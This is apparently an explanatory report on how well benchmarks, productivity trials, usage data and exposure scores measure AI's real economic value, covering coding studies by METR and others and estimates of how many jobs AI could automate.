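Suppose two models each write the same ten reports for a firm every week, and each gets nine right. Model A always fails on the same report, but Model B fails on a random one, so the firm can't tell in advance which of Model B's reports will be wrong. Both models would score 90% on a benchmark made of these reports.

If each report takes as long as the memo with the one-hour check, the firm spends 16.5 hours a week with model B, because someone must check all ten reports and redo one. With model A, the firm can eventually write the difficult report by hand and stop checking the other nine, so it spends 6.25 hours a week. It would have to start checking again if the developer updated the model or the reports changed.

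A benchmark can distinguish the two models by running every task several times and reporting the share of tasks that each model passes on every run. Over four runs, that share would be 90% for model A and about 66% for model B.

Showing that a model is very reliable takes many runs. In Barton's accounting study, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 86% would get the same score about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 98% or lower with the same confidence would take 149 successes in a row, on tasks as varied as the real work.

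### Code that passes its tests

Programming is a good field for comparing test scores with usable work because programmers already review one another's code. A programmer usually submits a change to a shared project as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and merge if they are satisfied. Most coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of this review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared passing tests with producing usable work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions closely and judged that none was ready to merge.

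Four of the 15 passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one had a mistake in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, compared with an average of 42 minutes each for all 15.

The 42 minutes of repairs is 36 minutes less than the original 1.3 hours, so this agent could have saved time despite a success rate of zero if instructing it and reviewing its code took less than 36 minutes in total. It could only have wasted time if a person had redone every failure from scratch. METR described its repair times as very rough, and the projects had unusually strict standards. On a small company's internal software, more of the code might have been acceptable as it was.

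METR (2026) later repeated the comparison with actual maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, and recruited four maintainers from three of those projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions.

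The maintainers accepted only 68% of proven human work, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model whose code they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, while some broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the problem.

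METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the models' code look better.

METR's result is good evidence that taking SWE-bench Verified scores at face value overstated how often an agent's first attempt was ready to use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so it would be a mistake to subtract 24 points from a late-2026 model's score. METR also found that the maintainers' scores had risen more slowly than the automatic ones, but the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at release.

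Automatic tests can also fail good code. OpenAI warns that the tests in a pull request may reject valid solutions because a programmer wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked for this in 27 of its problems and found one case, so overly strict tests probably had little effect on the comparison.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

A randomized trial can directly measure how much time AI saves after counting the time spent writing instructions, checking the output and fixing it. METR ran one in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed tasks they wanted to do on open-source projects where they had worked for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could,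 most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time. They knew their projects so well that they could do the work quickly by hand. This makes *h* small in the break-even rule, which raises the success rate that a system needs.

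Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or to later models. By late 2026 the models in the trial were far out of date, so the result no longer supports the claim that AI slows programmers down. It is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them. People's continued use of AI does not prove that it saves them time, since some participants said that working with it took less effort.

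METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced task times by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new one.

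The larger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, which METR attributed partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed.

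A trial can miss a real effect if programmers hold back the tasks where AI would help. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will show no saving.

Agents also made it harder to record time, because programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much selection could matter, and its estimated speed-up rises from about 6% to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Because of these problems, there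 is no reliable figure to replace the original 19% slowdown.

### More code at one company

Observational studies can follow far more people, including those who would refuse to give up AI for an experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output as merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

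The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to AI. Their main estimate is a 46% increase, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

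The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a revert usually requires someone to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change, so the figure misses bugs that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain.

Meanwhile, people were checking a smaller share of the code. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had reduced *r*, the checking time, but it may also have increased *m*, the share of mistakes that nobody catches. The flat revert rate suggests that *m* did not rise sharply, at least for mistakes that come to light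 within months.

The study supports the claim that programmers can submit much more code with AI without a visible rise in reverts, but it doesn't show that they produced twice as much value. The company was close to an ideal case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code from before 2022, the increase was only 12% and not statistically significant. Becker and colleagues' participants worked on old, complicated projects, which may partly explain why AI helped them so little.

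### From code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate product, since customers use the finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI from one stage of production to the next in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the year before.

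After adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. Someone could cite the same study to claim either that AI nearly triples programmers' output or that it raises it by less than a third.

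The 180% increase in commits includes the effect of autonomous agents, but the 30% increase in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, which can't release software themselves. Without the agents, commits increase by 140%, still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Someone must still review the code, test it and decide what to release, and more code is only a partial substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights for code *X* and human effort *E*, is

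*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*E*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* and *E* both start at 1, output *Y* is also 1. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because human effort stays the same.

New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, with little change in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

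The 30% figure has limits too. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and each release could contain more improvements than before. The app-store data also leave out software that companies build for internal use. The figure is better evidence that gains shrink between writing code and releasing software than of how much value AI adds.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, similarly reports that AI increased coding productivity but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

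The amount of code written is a poor measure of finished work, even when it is counted accurately. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

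### Making checking cheaper

All of these gaps can narrow. Better models succeed more often, and automated checking can reduce the time people spend on review. In the memo example, cutting that time from 2.5 hours to half an hour would lower the break-even success rate from 69% to 19%, even if the model's memos didn't improve.

An automated check can help even if it is imperfect and a person still reads whatever passes. Suppose a program catches 80% of the model's bad memos and never rejects a good one. If the model gets half of its memos right, the paralegal sees 60 of every 100, and 50 of those are good. If her own check takes 2.5 hours, the expected time falls from 4.75 hours to 3.75, just under the four hours she would need by hand. If the model keeps trying until a memo passes the program, and each attempt is independent, the time falls to about 3.4 hours. The saving would be smaller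 if the model repeated the same mistake and the program kept missing it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides direct evidence that newer models save more human time. In this pilot, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the work where AI would help most. The pilot covers one task and has no group without AI, so it measures the improvement between two models, not the total benefit of using one.

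Evidence on review time and effort is less encouraging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company, but AI-written pull requests still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

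Having AI review the code has not removed the burden either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid, which also takes time. The study did not find that AI review eliminated the difficulties caused by a larger volume of code, but its data are correlational, and interviews suggested that teams may have started using AI review because they already had too much to read.

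Epoch AI's tests of office work suggest that people will still have to check or repair much of what the newest models produce. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

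## Exposure, and claims that a percentage of jobs can be automated

Claims that AI could automate some percentage of a country's jobs usually come from exposure scores, which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could affect. To produce these scores, researchers typically ask people or a language model to read a one-line description of a task and judge whether AI would speed it up, without requiring any model to do the task. The claims rarely come from tests like those by METR and Epoch AI, which gave models real pieces of work and checked the results.

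Exposure is easy to confuse with capability, use, automation and job loss. One task in O\*NET is to authorise drug refills and give prescription information to pharmacies. Capability is whether a model can do this correctly, which a benchmark could test. Exposure is a judgment that AI could make the task much faster. Use means that clinic staff do the task with AI, automation means that AI does it in their place, and job loss means that the clinic employs fewer people as a result. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated this task as fully exposed. In a March 2026 study of how people were using Claude, Anthropic had not seen anyone use the model for this task.

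### How researchers build a score

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, designed the method that many later scores use. They had raters sort 19,265 O\*NET tasks into three groups. A task is directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. It is exposed with extra software if the same saving would require a product built on top of the model. All other tasks are unexposed. In the main version of the score, the three ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0.

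An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average of its tasks:

*E* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r* is a task's rating and *w* is its weight, with the weights summing to one. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. Later researchers often weight tasks by estimated working time.

The invented paralegal from earlier spends 20 hours a week on research and drafting, 8 on organising and filing, and 12 on clients, witnesses and trials. Raters might decide that ChatGPT could halve the time for research and drafting, that filing would need software connected to the firm's document system, and that the rest is unexposed. The score would then be (20 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 12 × 0) / 40, or 60%.

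Halving the 20 hours of research and drafting saves 10 hours, or 25% of the week, so the 60% score doesn't mean that AI could do 60% of the job. If someone built the filing software, the saving would rise to 14 hours, or 35%. The true savings could be larger, because a task counts if AI cuts the time it takes by at least half, but the score doesn't measure how much larger.

To produce a national figure, researchers choose a threshold exposure score and add up the jobs in every occupation that reaches it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that GPT-4's ratings from 2023 put paralegals at 53%. At the usual threshold of 50%, every paralegal job in the country therefore counts as exposed, while at 70% none does. A slightly stricter rater could have removed the whole occupation from the count at 50%.

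### Half the tasks or half the jobs

Suppose a country has 100 jobs with ten equally long tasks each, and AI can do 500 of the 1,000 tasks. A newspaper could report that AI can do 50% of the work. But those 500 tasks could be five in every job or all ten in 50 of the jobs. The share of jobs that count as exposed depends on how the tasks are distributed and on the threshold for counting a job as exposed.

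| A job counts as exposed if AI can do | Five tasks in each of 100 jobs | All ten tasks in 50 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| at least 10% of its tasks | 100% | 50% |
| at least half of its tasks | 100% | 50% |
| more than half of its tasks | 0% | 50% |
| all of its tasks | 0% | 50% |

"50% of the work" describes both countries equally well. In the first, AI can do exactly half of each person's job, so changing the threshold from "at least half" to "more than half" can change the headline from every job to no jobs. In the second, AI can do all the work that employers need from 50 people.

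The two best-known estimates from Eloundou and colleagues are that around 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and that about 19% could have at least half affected. Both figures come from the same ratings and differ because they use different thresholds. A worker who only just qualifies for the 80% might have four hours of exposed tasks in a 40-hour week, and halving the time spent on them would save two hours.

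The 19% figure counts tasks that need extra software as half, so it doesn't necessarily mean that half of these workers' tasks are exposed. An occupation scores 50% if all of its tasks need extra software, or if ChatGPT alone can speed up half of them and AI is no help with the rest. Eloundou and colleagues also published results for other ways of counting: 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only direct exposure counts, and up to 49% do if tasks that need extra software count in full.

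Mouchel and colleagues at MIT repeated this exercise with GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and with their own index, for which seven openly available models rated the tasks again in 2026. The table gives the number of US workers in occupations that score above 50%.

| Weight for tasks that need extra software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
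| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the same 2023 ratings, the share of workers counted as exposed ranges from about 4% to 57%, depending on the weight for software that doesn't exist yet. The weight also determines whether exposure looks higher in the new index or the old one. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle what the weight should be. That is true, but data can show whether somebody has built the software since 2023, and some of the disputed tasks should have moved into the direct group by now.

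The results also depend on who rates the tasks. People and GPT-4 put a task in the same group about 66% of the time. The human raters had experience judging language models' output, but few had experience in the occupations, and they mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. With the standard weight of 0.5, GPT-4's ratings place 28% of workers above the halfway mark, compared with 19% in the original study, which mainly used the human ratings.

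The 2026 ratings changed the scores of some occupations substantially. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match usage of Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 96% to 21% and the score for general paediatricians from 48% to 5%, while the score for paralegals rose from 53% to 86%. The new scores may be wrong, because the seven models that produced them are much smaller than the systems whose abilities they were rating, and nobody with experience of the occupations has checked the ratings.

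### The 47% and the 9%

The most famous estimate predates ChatGPT by almost a decade. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computerisation. With help from machine learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether computers could do all the work of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, based on O\*NET's ratings of features such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations with a modelled probability of computerisation above 70%.

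The 47% figure is the share of jobs in occupations that Frey and Osborne gave a probability above 70% of being automatable, so an occupation at 71% added all of its jobs to the total and one at 69% added none. The probability concerned whether computers could do the work, and they gave only a loose time frame of a decade or two, so the figure is not a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. It also depends heavily on their hand-made judgments. *Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the study, objects mainly to how subjectively they labelled whole occupations as automatable.

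People with the same job title often do different work. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends most of the week advising clients. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn allowed for this in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* by using survey data on individual workers' tasks. They found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

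Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's own estimates, so the drop from 47% to 9% doesn't reflect a lower assessment of what computers can do. They also kept the 70% threshold, which may account for part of the drop, because estimates for individual workers tend to bunch towards the middle of the scale and fewer of them exceed 70%. The 9% is still a better estimate of how many jobs consist almost entirely of automatable tasks, but it leaves out every job in which computers could do half the work.

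An exposure score made for one country may not fit another. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model rate O\*NET tasks separately for 124 countries, covering all kinds of automation, including AI. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, where firms may lack machinery or digital records, 43% of tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones. These ratings are a model's judgments too, but they predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed scores did in most of the countries Garg and colleagues checked.

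Two later studies also arrived at 47%, but they measured different things. The human raters in the study by Eloundou and colleagues judged that 47% of tasks were exposed if extra software counted in full. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. Frey and Osborne's 47% is a share of employment. A share of occupations counts an occupation with 500 workers as much as one with three million. Someone who saw all three figures in headlines might think that researchers had confirmed the original estimate.

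### The Iceberg Index

In November 2025, CBS News ran the headline *AI can already do the work of 12% of America's workforce*. The figure comes from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere. It estimated that AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion.

The share of wages exposed to AI can differ from the share of workers whose jobs it can do. Suppose an office has a manager who earns $200,000 and four assistants who earn $50,000 each. If AI can perform half of the manager's skills and none of the assistants', 25% of the office's wage value is exposed, but AI can't do anybody's whole job. Chopra and colleagues also estimate that AI can perform about 16% of labour tasks, so the percentage depends on the unit even within their study.

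The index does not measure how well AI does the work either. Chopra and colleagues catalogued over 13,000 AI products and counted a skill as automatable if there were tools that a language model could use for relevant tasks. They assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation transfers to others, which they say makes the result an upper bound, but elsewhere they call their estimates of immediate exposure conservative. A reader can't tell from this whether 11.7% is more likely to be too high or too low.

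In a comparison with Anthropic's data on real use of AI, the method sorted 69% of states into the same third as the data did. Guessing would get about a third right. But this test used only the part of the index that covers technology occupations, which accounts for 2.2% of wages. The other occupations, which supply most of the 11.7%, had no such check.

Chopra and colleagues write that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects". Fortune (2025) also reported that the index is not designed to forecast specific layoffs, but the article's web address contains the claim that AI can already "replace" nearly 12% of the workforce. People who share the link may read only the address.

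### The Senate staff report

In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the US Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, under Senator Bernie Sanders, published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT to judge how far these technologies could do the tasks in O\*NET's job descriptions. The estimate included 89% of fast food and counter workers and 64% of accountants.

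Eloundou and colleagues also asked a language model, so that is not the main problem with the Senate staff's number. But they compared the model's ratings with people's and described the result as potential exposure, with no timetable. The Senate staff's number looks like a forecast because it comes with a count of jobs and a date. A chatbot's opinion about whether a machine could take an order at a counter is poor evidence of how many restaurants will buy one by 2035.

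Six months later, OpenAI used its own model to help classify occupations and placed many food-service workers among those facing less immediate change. The two exercises differ in scope, because the Senate staff included robots and looked ten years ahead. Even so, their AI-generated estimates for fast food workers are hard to reconcile.

### Scores based on what people do with chatbots

Some researchers now start from records of how people use AI, which reduces the guesswork. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. A model matched each conversation to O\*NET's 332 broad work activities. An activity counts towards an occupation's "AI applicability score" if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. It counts for more if Copilot usually completed the request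 and showed it could handle a good part of the activity.

Interpreters, writers and customer service representatives were near the top of the ranking by Tomlinson and colleagues, all of whom worked at Microsoft. News sites turned the ranking into lists of the jobs that AI was most likely to eliminate, although the researchers had warned that it "would be a mistake" to conclude that high-scoring occupations would lose jobs or wages. They chose the 0.05% cut-off because it separated occupations well, so their scores are better for comparing occupations than for estimating how much of any one occupation AI can do.

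Some of the comparisons are also odd. Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30, while lawyers and judges score 0.17. Legal support workers, most of whom are paralegals, score 0.06, the same as farm workers. A paralegal who saw only this ranking would feel safe because her occupation is near the bottom, but the 86% from Mouchel and colleagues puts it near the top of a different scale. Usage data can't distinguish work that AI is unable to do from work that nobody brought to a free chatbot in 2024.

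Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure counts a task as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed and usage records show that people use Claude for it enough at work. Tasks that people hand over fully to Claude get full weight, and tasks they do together with it get half. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score is 94% and the observed score is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%.

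This corrects one common error by separating what AI might do from what people have been seen doing with it. But 75% coverage doesn't mean Claude does three quarters of programmers' work. According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task needs only 100 observations to pass Anthropic's filter, whether those are nearly all the instances of the task in the country or a tiny fraction. They also point out that a task rated as unexposed in 2023 can never count, however often people now use Claude for it. Anthropic also can't observe lawyers' use of specialised legal products.

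Fortune (2026) said the study showed that AI adoption is a fraction of what is feasible. That treats one company's traffic as adoption in general, and ratings from 2023 as the limit of what is feasible. The article's web address contains the phrase "great recession for white collar workers", which refers to a hypothetical case in the study. Anthropic's economists used that case to illustrate how large a rise in unemployment their method could detect. The rise they found was too small to distinguish from zero.

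### OpenAI's four groups

In April 2026, OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which calls exposure alone "too blunt" to predict which jobs AI will disrupt. For each of 921 occupations, Richmond asked whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether the work still needs a person for legal, personal or physical reasons, and whether customers will buy enough more of the service to keep people employed if AI makes it cheaper.

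The answers sort US jobs into four groups: 18% are at relatively high risk of automation, 24% are likely to reorganise, 12% could grow, and 46% face less immediate change. The second question fixes some obvious mistakes. For example, court reporters have one of the highest exposure scores, but in most places the law requires a person to certify the transcript.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because the framework uses the 2023 exposure ratings and GPT-5.4 judged human necessity and demand. Richmond describes the demand estimates as the least directly observed part of the framework and says that the groups are not forecasts of job losses. The framework still improves on an exposure score alone, because anyone who disagrees with a classification can see which of the three answers to dispute.

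Richmond checked the groups against ChatGPT use with a measure called realised exposure, which compares a task's share of ChatGPT conversations with its share of the country's working time. A task with equal shares counts as fully realised. Realised exposure was 23.8% in the high-risk group and 6.4% in the group with less immediate change, but these figures are not shares of work that ChatGPT does. If workers used ChatGPT only once a year, but spread their questions across tasks in proportion to working time, realised exposure would still be at its maximum.

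OpenAI itself introduced another error in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). Richmond reports that use is about three times as high in the high-risk group as in jobs facing less immediate pressure. OpenAI's version says it is three times as high as in the whole workforce. Weighting Richmond's four groups by employment gives average use of about 13.5% across the workforce, so the true ratio is less than two.

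The companies behind these studies have competing interests in the results. High exposure suggests a huge market for their products, while a finding of little job loss weakens the case for regulating them. Kollmeyer (2026), in an article for MarketWatch, presented the OpenAI framework as a sign that even the company's top economist, Ronnie Chatterji, considered the AI job apocalypse overstated. In the report itself, Chatterji warned against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. Outsiders can't fully check such studies because the conversations are private, but Microsoft and Anthropic have released scores that other researchers can reanalyse.

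### Whether the scores predict anything

The main argument for exposure scores is that they can cover every occupation cheaply, while the benchmarks on Mercor's map miss most occupations. A labour ministry with money for ten workplace studies could reasonably use exposure scores to decide where to start. Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the danger is without predicting the date. The comparison fairly describes the index's purpose, but earthquake maps draw on long records of past earthquakes, and exposure scores have a much shorter record.

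Exposure ratings predict roughly where people use AI. About 97% of Claude use is on tasks that the 2023 ratings classed as exposed, which make up only about half of all tasks. Microsoft's scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The ratings are much worse at finer distinctions. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that were both rated as exposed, where only one had recorded Claude use. The task with recorded use had the higher 2023 rating in 54% of pairs, counting ties as half, when guessing would achieve 50%.

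Predictions about employment have a weaker record. Anthropic's economists note that a prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs still had healthy growth ten years later. *Behind the headline number* tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities against changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. The probabilities added no predictive power to an older measure based on how routine an occupation's tasks are. Fortune's article on the Iceberg Index cites MIT Sloan research that found no broad net job losses from AI exposure between 2010 and 2023, but that period ended just as chatbots were spreading.

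Observed exposure matches official projections somewhat better than the 2023 ratings do. For every 10-percentage-point increase in observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less job growth between 2024 and 2034. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. However, this is agreement between two forecasts, and Anthropic notes that the government's past projections added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends.

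The agreement also depends on who uses the chatbots. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared eleven exposure measures and found that none of those based on a company's usage data had a rank correlation above 0.33 with the distribution of US employment across occupational groups. Reweighting the data to match the workforce weakened the link between exposure and projected job growth by nearly half, from −0.70 to −0.38 per standard deviation of exposure.

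Unemployment has not followed the scores so far. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points in the OpenAI framework's high-risk group and by 0.6 in the group with less immediate change. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure and found no significant difference in how their unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release. Its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so the result can rule out a large rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers but not a small one.

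The clearest sign that exposure may predict employment comes from data on young workers. Anthropic found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a new job in a highly exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. It found no such drop among older workers. A separate study of payroll data by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment in exposed occupations fell by 6% to 16% in the same age group, mostly because firms hired less. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to university, and many of them would never appear as unemployed in Anthropic's survey data.

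## From automated tasks to employment

Suppose an exposure score is accurate, and AI can greatly speed up 60% of the work in some occupation. The number of jobs could still go up or down, depending on how much the other 40% limits output and how much more of the work customers buy once it is cheaper.

### Speed and demand

If AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, output per worker rises by a factor of

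1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same calculation applies to jobs. If AI makes 60% of a job ten times as fast, work that took 100 hours takes 40 + 6 = 46, so each worker produces 2.17 times as much. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, and each worker would produce only 2.5 times as much. If AI instead made 90% of the job ten times as fast, each worker would produce 5.3 times as much.

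Automating new tasks tends to matter more for productivity growth than speeding up tasks that are already automated. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that without automating any more tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth through 2023, even if machines had improved as quickly as they did.

Higher output per worker reduces employment only if sales grow more slowly than output per worker. Economists describe the response of sales to price with the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 1.5%. If the price falls in line with labour cost, customers buy 2.17^*e* times as much, and each worker produces 2.17 times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

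2.17^*e* / 2.17 = 2.17^(*e* − 1).

For the same AI and the same exposure score, employment is multiplied by 0.68 if the elasticity is 0.5, a loss of about a third of the jobs. If the elasticity is 1.5, employment is multiplied by 1.47, an increase of almost half.

The calculation assumes that labour is the only cost, that AI is free, and that firms pass on the whole saving. If labour is half the cost and other costs stay the same, cutting hours to 46% of the original level lowers the price only to 73% of the original. The table shows how much this changes the result.

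| Elasticity of demand | Employment if labour is the whole cost | Employment if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 | 0.74 |
| 2.5 | 3.21 | 1.01 |

When labour is half the cost, the elasticity of demand must be about 2.5 to keep employment constant. People who expect cheaper services to create jobs often leave this out. The formula also assumes that wages and quality stay constant. It uses a single elasticity for a price that may fall by more than half, but economists usually estimate elasticities from much smaller price changes.

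### Tasks that depend on one another

Amdahl's law, like the earlier paralegal example, assumes that tasks don't affect one another. But in the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a single badly done task reduces the value of everything else. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Joshua Gans, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, applies this model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When AI takes over one essential task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

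Suppose a job has four essential tasks and a worker spends ten hours a week on each. The quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the four qualities multiplied together. AI then takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did. The worker can now spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three, and the value of the work rises to 2.37 times what it was (1.33³). Someone who only added up the hours would have predicted a gain of a third.

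In this example, it would be worth giving AI the first task even if it reached only 42% of the worker's original quality. The second task would require 59% and the third 100%. The last would require 400%, because by then the worker spends all 40 hours on it. This calculation ignores wages. A firm that handed over all four tasks would save the whole salary, so it might accept worse work.

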